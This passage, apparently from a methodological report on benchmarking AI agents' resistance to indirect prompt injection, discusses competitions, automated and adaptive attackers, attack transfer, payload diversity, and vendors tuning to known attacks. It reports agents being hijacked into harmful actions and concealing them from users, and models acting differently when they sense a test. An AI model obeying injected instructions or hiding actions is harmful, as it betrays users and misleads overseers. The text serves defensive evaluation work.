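|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Low | Same text for all, but some vendors may have trained on similar attacks | High |
| Human red-teamers | Usually high | Depends on how evenly people divide their skill and effort | Low |
| Automated adaptive attacker | Mostly computing, sometimes with costly training | Same procedure for all, but it may suit some products better | Moderate if the tester fixes the attacker's version and settings |
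| Payloads transferred from other models | Low once someone has found them | Depends on which models they came from | High |

A static set can be very small. Reflection tested Beam and ten other models with a single message template from AgentDojo, the public benchmark. The ASR ranged from zero to 43.4% over 949 attacked runs per model on Reflection's version of the benchmark. This was enough to identify the weakest models but not to rank the strongest, four of which were at 0.6% or below. Reflection says that the test measures resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt. The template's success also depends on the benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis found that it succeeded against the model Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios but in none of the Arena's 41 scenarios. Static sets also become less useful as vendors learn from them.

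Adaptive attacks can greatly change how models compare. Damianakis and Psounis let an automated attacker rewrite that template up to 600 times per scenario, and its success rate on Qwen3.6-35B rose from 10.4% to 68.2%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 it rose only from 4.1% to 6.2%, or from four to six of the 97 scenarios. Qwen looked about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku in the static test and eleven times as vulnerable in the adaptive test. The two models faced different selections of scenarios, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change. Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker, however. SecurityWeek reported that it raised the ASR in 16 of 24 tests of defences for Gemini 2.0.

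*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. Machine-learning papers often use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who keeps revising the attack after seeing the results. A test can include either without the other, so a report should state what the attacker knew and how often it could revise the attack.

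People remain useful because they can invent kinds of attack that an automated system wouldn't look for. Google uses specialised human teams to look for new attacks on its Workspace products. But Google DeepMind (2025) called manual search slow and inefficient, and gave this as one reason for building an automated attacker. A human team's results are also hard to repeat, since its members learn as they go. If they test product A on Monday and product B on Friday, B faces more experienced attackers. Randomising the order in which each person tests the products reduces this bias.

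### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt or $4.60 per success, which is cheap, though these figures leave out staff and the cost of running the models.

The competition used 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues excluded four from the main results because they belonged to an opening round, leaving 37. Each scenario began with a recorded conversation and had one gap for the participant to fill, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The model then had a single turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls, and the participant couldn't send a second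 message.

To win, a participant usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealing both the injection and the harmful action from the user. Each score had to exceed 7. Thirty-two scenarios required passing both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the model.

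Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The published ASR is the number of successes divided by all attempts, so an attack that worked but wasn't submitted counts as a failure.

The ASRs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR rose to 16.2% when it operated a graphical interface. General ability was a poor guide to resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but Kimi K2's ASR was only 4.8%.

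The concealment criterion made the gap between the best and worst models look larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in 53% of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the attempts where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Under the competition's rules, attackers were therefore 17 times as successful against Gemini as against Opus, but they were only about eight times as successful at causing the harmful action. A company that cares about unwanted payments, concealed or not, should use the second comparison.

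To make the comparison fairer, the competition showed each participant the models under random names and in an order that differed from person to person, so nobody could pick out a famous target. But participants could choose how much effort to give each model and scenario, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's ASR and how many people had attacked it. This gives some reassurance that differences in the number of attackers didn't skew the results, but differences in their skill could still have done so.

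Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking off. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best and worst models were compared under different thinking settings. In a later test of Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without, but in the earlier browser results for Opus 4.8, they succeeded more often with thinking. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters, so the attack success rates apply to the models, not to finished products.

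### How attacks transfer between models

Competitions also produce payloads that testers can reuse. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. They published the results as a matrix, with rows for the models the attacks had originally succeeded against and columns for the models they were then run against. The table summarises part of the matrix.

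| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on all the others, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit some basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weak model.

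There are other possible explanations. Each attack ran again in its original scenario, and attackers had beaten Opus in only a minority of scenarios. If those scenarios were unusually easy, attacks in them would do well against any model. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenarios would separate the strength of the attacks from the ease of the scenarios. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and then adapt it for another, so some of the attacks that beat Opus may have first been developed against the models to which they later "transferred". And with only 44 attacks, the true value of the lowest rate, measured at 44%, could easily be 30% or 59%.

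The source of the attacks matters when building a test, because attacks that worked only on weak models would give every strong product a score near zero. For instance, the 95 attacks the organisers released publicly had succeeded against Qwen but not against any closed model, so they are of little use for ranking closed products.

Where the attacks come from can also bias the comparison. A weak model could supply up to 369 of the set's 2,679 attacks, while Opus supplied 44, so weak models faced many more attacks already known to work on them. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus, and roughly a third of those had succeeded against it before. The set probably still puts the models in roughly the right order, but it exaggerates the differences between them. A tester could avoid this by taking all the attacks from models outside the comparison, or an equal number from each model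 inside it.

### Rewording is not variety

A set of several thousand attacks may contain only a few ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with similar text, the largest group had 63 nearly identical payloads, all from one participant, which had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 attacks greatly overstates their coverage of possible attacks.

PIPETTE (He and colleagues) shows why this matters for defence. Vendors often use an automated attacker to collect successful payloads, then train the model to resist them. The study did this with two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested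 both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the payload, and supervised training has the model copy correct behaviour. They also built their own attacker. The table converts their percentages to the number of hijacked tasks out of 40, under whichever of the three new attacks did best.

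| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on their own attacker's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

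The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is weaker than "three of four" suggests. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, and the results differed by only one task in one comparison and two in the other. The evidence comes mostly from the first row, where the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to +41.

The last column is more convincing. The attacker that He and colleagues built collected the most payloads, 8,299 from Qwen and 2,112 from Llama, and produced the strongest defence every time. It earned an extra reward whenever a successful payload used a strategy it hadn't found before, so a large collection evidently does no harm if it is varied. The three attackers differed in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

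RL-Hammer and PISmith already had features meant to encourage variety, but in the payloads' text rather than in their strategy. RL-Hammer can reward payloads that share few words or that a model rates as far apart in meaning. Its attacker model earned that reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. Two payloads that use the same strategy on different tasks also look different because they contain different names, addresses and account numbers.

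He and colleagues instead had a language model describe how each payload redirected the agent, and combined similar descriptions into a list of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each attacker's list explained an unseen family of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. These scores depend on a language model's judgement and on one family of attacks, but they fit the training results. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a study in which adding attacks based on two templates to a model's training data raised its ASR on an unfamiliar family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

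Counting techniques requires an agreed list. One candidate is PIAtlas, a taxonomy published in *SoK* (2026), which sorts payloads by how they were constructed. Damianakis and Psounis used a version with 34 techniques to label several attackers' successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates below are for roughly equal amounts of compute, except for the fixed template. The technique counts come from runs that were sometimes longer.

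| Attacker | Scenarios with at least one success | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 10.4% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill, a trained attacker | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed template | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, with a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the widest range of attacks succeeded in about half as many scenarios as the most successful one. More than 99% of the successful attacks from Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority, so Climbing the Hill would be a poor test for other weaknesses in a product.

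AutoPI has an advantage because it takes its ideas from the same list that is used to count techniques. It also had more attempts per scenario. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Its lead over Climbing the Hill, which had 16.5 techniques, remained substantial.

The number of payloads per technique can reverse a ranking. Suppose a static set has 1,000 payloads, of which 900 use one technique and the other 100 are divided equally among ten more. Product A always resists the common technique but fails against the others 20% of the time, while product B fails 5% of the time against everything. A's ASR is 2% averaged over payloads but 18% averaged over techniques, while B's is 5% either way. The payload average may still be the better guide if real attackers also favour the common technique. But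 publishing it alone would hide A's weakness, so it makes sense to publish both averages, along with the number of techniques that beat each product at least once.

### Budgets and attacker bias

Tests with an adaptive attacker need a limit on its effort, usually a number of attempts per scenario. This works well when the same attacker tests every product, but less well when the attackers differ, because one attacker's attempt can take far more computing than another's. Damianakis and Psounis estimated that an attempt takes 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor for AutoPI and 14.5 seconds for PIMiner, including PIMiner's preparation. The same amount of computing allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario by AutoPI, but only 32 by PIMiner and 41 by Climbing the Hill.

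Training before the test is also part of the attacker's budget, even if it doesn't count as an attempt. Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt and PIMiner in 31.9%, compared with 10.4% for the fixed template. PIMiner had built its library by attacking the same model on the same benchmark. A tester who gives two attackers one attempt each may therefore be comparing an untrained attacker with one that has already trained on the test.

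A comparison of products can be unfair if the attacker has trained against some of the models but not others. Reflection hired Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. For the injection test, Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs, inserted Shade's payloads and had the tested model continue from there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that comparisons between models need caution because Shade had trained against Claude models. Its attacks may therefore be better prepared for some models than for others, even if it makes 200 attempts against each.

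The direction and size of this bias are hard to know without testing. Shade was trained against Claude models, which may bias the comparison against Claude. But that training could instead have made Shade a better attacker in general, since the Arena's transfer results suggest that attacks developed against a robust model can work at least as well on weaker ones.

A comparison can also be biased in a model's favour if the vendor trained the model against the attacker. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so a comparison that used GPT-Red would probably favour them. A tester should publish which models the attacker trained on and, as far as vendors will disclose this, which models were trained against it.

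A practical check is to repeat the comparison with a second attacker that was developed differently from the first. He et al. ran two automated searches, TAP and a genetic search, against three models without their extra training, with about 250 attempts per task in each case.

| Model | ASR with TAP | ASR with genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 70.0% |
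| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 92.5% |

The rates depend heavily on the attacker, but both searches rank the models in the same order. With 40 tasks per model, the 10-point gap between Qwen and GPT-OSS under TAP could be chance, but getting the same order from a second search makes the ranking somewhat more believable. If the order had reversed, the tester would have had good reason not to declare a winner. Both searches used the same small models to write and judge the attacks, so they could share a bias.

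### One common attacker, or one for each product

The main argument for using one attacker on every product is that differences in the results are then more likely to come from the products. Damianakis and Psounis used the same open model to write the attacks against every target, both for this reason and so that other researchers could repeat the test. If each product had its own attacker, a low ASR might mean that the product was robust or that its attacker was weak. Vendors that tested their own products would also have an incentive to use a weak one.

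The argument for tuning is that a serious attacker would do it. Products have different tools and safeguards, and a general attacker may miss an important weakness in one of them. Damianakis and Psounis describe a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used those techniques too, but apparently spent too many of its attempts on others. A product with an unusual weakness could therefore do well in a common test but resist real attacks poorly.

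A reasonable compromise is to standardise the procedure and let the injected instructions differ between products. The tester runs a fresh copy of the same attacker against each product, choosing an attacker that has never trained on any of them. Each copy gets the same number of practice attempts, then the same number of scored attempts on scenarios it hasn't practised on. This tunes the attacks to each product without putting any product at a disadvantage because of the attacker's earlier training. It won't remove every bias, because some products may be easier for that attacker to learn about, but the tester can run a second attacker to see how much the choice of attacker affects the results.

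The tester can also hire specialists to look for the worst weakness in each product. Their findings are useful to buyers and vendors, but the ranking should exclude them unless the specialists applied similar time and skill to every product. If the tester reports each product's worst result across several attackers, every product must face all of them, because an extra attacker can make a product's worst result worse but never better.

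How much practice to allow the attacker depends on the threat model. The attacker in the office-supplies example has a copy of the product to practise on and 15 attempts in a week, so payloads tuned to each product are the better match. Someone who plants one payload on a public page can't tune it to every agent that might read it, so a common set of payloads is closer to that situation.

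## Preventing products from being tuned to known attacks

Once a shared set of payloads is public, a vendor can lower its ASR by tuning its product to recognise them. Customers gain little from this, because attackers can write new ones. A security team may do this without any intent to cheat, simply by collecting published attacks and fixing whatever gets through. Afterwards, those attacks can't be used to measure how well the product resists others.

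### How tuning lowers the score

The most direct way to tune a product to known attacks is to train its model on published ones. The model may then learn only what those attacks look like. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) looks for shortcuts in models trained this way, such as reacting to a passage's position, to certain trigger words or to an unfamiliar topic. It tests for the topic shortcut by measuring how much the training lowers the models' accuracy on ordinary benchmark problems that contain no attack.

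Filters can learn similar shortcuts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests injection filters, attributes their errors to surface features that happen to accompany attacks in the training examples. A filter that relies on these features may block a harmless email that quotes a famous attack but let through an attack phrased in a new way. Harmless messages that resemble attacks, which a test needs anyway to measure false alarms, can therefore help expose a filter that matches wording.

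A vendor can also fit a product to a benchmark without training on it. Suppose the vendor tries 30 versions of its standing instructions and ships the one with the lowest ASR. That score will be low partly because of luck and partly because of quirks in the benchmark's scenarios. Safeguards that don't depend on an attack's wording can have this problem too. For example, Zhao and colleagues wrote some of their tool-call rules for the specific resources their attacks targeted.

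A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave more carefully. A mailbox with only four emails or a shop with only three products can be a clue. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recommended work on evaluation awareness in a comment to NIST about agent security, but there is little public evidence on how much it affects injection tests. New payloads won't help if the environment still looks like a test, but a tester can compare results from the same payloads in a sparse environment and in one as cluttered as a real user's.

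### Known attacks compared with new ones

The US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an early demonstration of the problem in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this agent, using a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and tested the attacks on tasks they had held back. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

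The model is long out of date, but the design is still good. Holding back user tasks kept the attackers from tailoring their payloads to the tasks used for scoring, which would have been another form of tuning.

The new attacks were aimed at this model and may have been stronger, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic had trained the model on AgentDojo's payloads. Running the new attacks on the previous version too would have helped distinguish these explanations. Comparisons also need to use the same number of attempts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% with no change to the attacks.

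In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to succeed and gave it ample computing power. The ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Two of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without such defences. This suggests the defences blocked AgentDojo's particular payloads but did not block any entire type of attack.

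These results come from a very strong attacker. When testing filters, for instance, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, which someone attacking a commercial product could rarely see. They also warn against using their rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A weaker attacker can also expose the problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that generates new payloads for each agent and defence. Its attacker sees only whether a payload succeeded, doesn't know which defence is in place, and has a small number of attempts. The table compares results from the three studies.

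| Model or defence | Known attacks | New attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | CAISI |
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a filter, with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |

The attack success rate against PIGuard reached 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the filter's three results of 0%, 28% and 71% show that a score means little without a description of the attacker.

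Ma and colleagues found that five defences kept the attack success rate near zero against fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent still did so against new payloads. Progent limits tool calls, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Defences of this kind probably benefit less from familiar attack wording, though Progent did poorly when Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to a different harness.

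Other studies also find a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, but its size can mislead. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tested, with ASRs above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the results of the most successful attack on each defence. With Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on a subset of 40 that the study calls vulnerable. Some of the gap may therefore exist because those 40 cases were easier to attack, and scoring the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

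### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Keeping payloads secret from the vendor prevents it from training on them, but a low score on secret payloads can still mislead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more detail on the commissioned test of 72 scenarios mentioned at the start. Trajectory Labs kept all the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, had an ASR of 5.83%.

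Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the tested models faced them for the first time. Anthropic therefore can't have reached zero by training on these payloads. But the attackers hadn't adapted to any of the tested products, and Anthropic may have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its later models.

The test also shows little about what Auto Mode itself adds, because almost no attacks succeeded even with its checks off. The latest Claude models had an average ASR of only 0.09% in that condition, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Codex's checks had more attacks to stop, and they cut Sol's ASR from 19.03% to 5.83%.

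The contrasting rate of 60–80% comes from a targeted attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported it on 26 August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five runs, three of five and four of five. The pooled count is 10 of 15, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 85%. This rate is for one line of attack, not an average over many scenarios, but it is too high to be explained by chance if the true rate were near zero.

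The two tests may not measure the same thing. Willison later agreed with a commenter that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. A tester using a strict definition would exclude the case from an injection attack success rate, but a buyer concerned about whether a hostile website can cause harm would want it included. The threat model should define whether such cases count before testing begins.

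The zero result is good evidence about those 72 scenarios and attacks developed on an older model, but it doesn't show what a skilled person could do after studying the current product. To estimate that, a comparison has to include a skilled person who studies the product and attacks it.

Anthropic also describes a test that addresses tuning more directly. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to test whether Auto Mode's classifier would catch them. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, and then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the attacks Anthropic had been shown. Across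 both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Separate before-and-after rates for each set would have been more useful, because a much larger improvement on the shared set would suggest tuning.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Vendors can't train on payloads they have never seen | Readers have to trust whoever keeps the set |
| Private leaderboard | One secret set can serve many vendors | Outsiders can't check the scenarios or the scoring |
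| Regular replacement | Leaked payloads soon go out of use | New attacks cost money, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable |
| New scenarios | Rules fitted to old tasks and tools stop helping | Someone has to build and check each scenario |
| Old and fresh payloads together | A gap can reveal tuning | The number of attempts roughly doubles |

A held-out test set doesn't protect against tuning if the vendor controls it, because the vendor can look at it, change it or test on it as often as it likes. *PIDS-Bench* notes that the makers of several injection filters publish scores on their own private test sets, which they haven't frozen and nobody else can check.

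Even a set of attacks kept by an outsider becomes less secret with use. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, so each attempt sends the vendor a copy of the payload. The tester can turn off data sharing where the product allows it and use accounts that don't identify the tester, but it is safer to assume that a payload stops being secret after its first use and to keep some unused ones for later rounds.

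Private leaderboards face the same problem over a longer period. ART (Agent Red Teaming) is a benchmark built from a competition with 1.8 million submissions. Zhao and colleagues describe it as one of the industry's standard private benchmarks and say its organisers keep it private to reduce overfitting and misuse. But keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Shaw could discover one benchmark's undelivered payloads because its software was open to inspection.

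Regularly replacing test attacks limits how long a leaked payload is useful. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such competitions are particularly valuable now that models increasingly resist known fixed attacks. Automated attackers like AutoDojo's can supply new payloads more cheaply, but vendors can also run a public attacker and train against its output.

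Tests need new scenarios as well as new wording, because a product may be tuned to the old tasks. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs several benchmarks, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. CAISI added three kinds of harmful goal to AgentDojo, including mass theft of a user's files, and the agent it tested frequently complied.

The user's request should vary as well. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, without naming an action. Vague requests are common in ordinary use, and a benchmark with only precise requests would miss this weakness.

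### Measuring the gap between old and fresh payloads

Suppose a tester has a set of payloads that has been public for a year and writes fresh ones for the same scenarios. Two products each face 400 attempts with the old payloads and 400 with the fresh ones. The tester also runs a reference model released before the old payloads came out, so it can't have been trained on them. The figures are invented.

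| | Successes with old payloads | Successes with fresh payloads | Gap | Fresh rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 4 (1%) | 36 (9%) | 8 points | 9 |
| Product B | 16 (4%) | 24 (6%) | 2 points | 1.5 |
| Reference model | 80 (20%) | 96 (24%) | 4 points | 1.2 |

With the old payloads, A looks four times as resistant as B. Results on the reference model suggest that the fresh payloads are 1.2 times as strong. If that factor applied to both products, we would expect about 5 successes against A and 19 against B. Chance could explain the difference between 19 and the 24 observed against B, but not the difference between 5 and the 36 observed against A. The gap between old and fresh payloads is 6 points wider for A than for B, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points if all the attempts are independent. A's prior exposure to the old payloads is a likely explanation.

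The tester can conclude only that A's lead on the old payloads disappeared with fresh ones. The result doesn't show that B is better than A, because the difference between 9% and 6% has an interval of about −1 to +7 points and could be luck.

The ranking should use the score on fresh payloads, because that is closer to what the buyer wants to know. The gap between the old and fresh scores is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't count against a product. A product with an ASR of 1% on old payloads and 3% on fresh ones still did better against new attacks than a product with 6% on both.

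The reference model is the weakest part of this method. Its factor of 1.2 may not apply to a much stronger product. If the old payloads worked only on weak models, every strong product would score near zero on them, and better fresh attacks would produce a gap between the old and fresh scores even if no product had been tuned. So the reference should be about as resistant as the products. That is hard to arrange because the most resistant models tend to be recent and may have been trained on the old payloads.

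A random split avoids the problem. The tester writes all the payloads at once, publishes a randomly chosen half and keeps the rest private. A year later, the tester runs both halves against every new product. Because the split was random, the halves should be equally strong on average. If a product resists the published half better than chance would explain, that is good evidence that it was tuned to those payloads.

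This takes patience, and it detects only tuning to the specific payloads that were published. Both halves use the same techniques, so a vendor that had learned those techniques from the published half would do well on both. The vendor may have made real progress against those techniques, but its scores would be little evidence of resistance to others. A separate set of payloads built on new techniques would test that resistance.

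### Unequal advantages in a shared benchmark

Attacks can also be kept secret from some vendors but not others. Dziemian and colleagues gave each laboratory that took part in the Arena the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta had also helped design the scenarios.

Sharing the data lets vendors fix weaknesses they didn't know about. But a participating laboratory can also train its next model on attacks that later appear in the benchmark, while an outsider gets only the small public release. Participants also benefit unequally, because a laboratory receives more successful attacks if its models failed more often. The July 2026 comparison of Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol used attacks from this competition. Both vendors had been involved, but a vendor that hadn't taken part would have started at a disadvantage.

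Newer models have a different advantage, which is that they face only attacks developed on other models. Dziemian and colleagues later ran their 2,679 successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which faced attacks that people had developed against it.

The published figures are enough to limit how much this matters. At most 369 of the attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rate of 45% means about 1,206 successes. Suppose all 369 of those attacks worked again, which is the most that the model's own attacks could have contributed. The other 2,310 attacks would then have succeeded about 837 times:

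(1,206 − 369) ÷ (2,679 − 369) = 36%

Even in this extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on other models' attacks is more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's 16%, so the newer model clearly resisted this collection better. But some attacks credited to other models may have started as attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 16% is also weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Pro would fare if hundreds of people spent three weeks attacking it directly.

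Sometimes the bias strengthens a conclusion. Kimi K2 with thinking off, the other late addition, did slightly worse than the version with thinking on, even though the thinking version had faced attacks developed against it during the competition. Without that disadvantage, the thinking version's lead would probably have been larger.

### Secrecy and repeatability

Anyone can repeat a fully public test, but vendors can train on all of it. Keeping the test fully secret makes such training hard, but it also makes the results hard to check. Zhao and colleagues made LivePI open, in deliberate contrast to ART. That suits a benchmark meant for studying how attacks work on each surface, but future products may do well on LivePI simply because their developers had access to it.

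As a compromise, the Arena's organisers, Dziemian and colleagues, released the test kit without the attacks, so other researchers can inspect the scenarios and run their own payloads against any model. They published only the 95 attacks on Qwen, but offer to run the full benchmark on request.

This protects the payloads fairly well and lets outsiders look for errors in the scenarios and scoring. But nobody outside the arrangement can reproduce a published ASR, and a vendor with the kit can still tune to the 41 scenarios by writing thousands of its own attacks for them and training on those. OpenAI has already rebuilt the Arena's test for its automated attacker, which shows this is practical.

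It makes sense to publish the threat model, the scoring rules, the software and a few sample scenarios, but to keep the scored scenarios and their payloads secret. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result can check the secret files. Before testing, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of these files, which is a short string computed from their contents that changes if anyone edits them. Once a set of scenarios is retired, the tester can give it to qualified researchers, who can use the hash to confirm that the files haven't changed and then rerun the attacks on any product version that is still available.

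## Comparing products that change every few weeks

Some of the product versions in a comparison may no longer be available when someone wants to repeat it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their main models every two or three months, and changed the software around them more often. An update can also arrive during a test.

### What can change without the tester doing anything

The model is the easiest part to keep fixed, at least through an API. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model name such as claude-opus-5 always refers to the same trained model, although some models older than Claude 4.6 also have short names that move to the latest dated version. OpenAI also offers dated versions of many models, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. But its name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists five versions of chat-latest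 between 5 May and 7 October, so a tester who used that name throughout would have combined results from five different models.

A product's behaviour can change even when its name and model don't. Anthropic warns that it may update the safety classifiers and other software used to serve a model, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. Results on visual tasks improved under the same model names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The effect on an injection test is hard to predict, because an agent that reads screenshots better may finish more tasks but also read more payloads.

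The table gives examples of other changes, mostly from OpenAI's changelog and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Part of the product | Example from 2026 | What customers can fix or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | On 30 October, OpenAI's hosted agents began summarising long conversations in the background by default | Developers can switch back |
| Tools | On 7 October, Anthropic stopped its hosted agents from fetching web addresses that hadn't already appeared in the session | Developers can choose between dated versions of some tools |
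| Filters | Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers that can refuse a request | Developers can see that a refusal happened, but can't fix the classifiers' version |
| Thinking | Claude Sonnet 5 thinks by default, unlike its predecessor | Developers can set the level on most models, but can't turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Permissions | Claude Code made Auto Mode its default in August | Users can change the setting |
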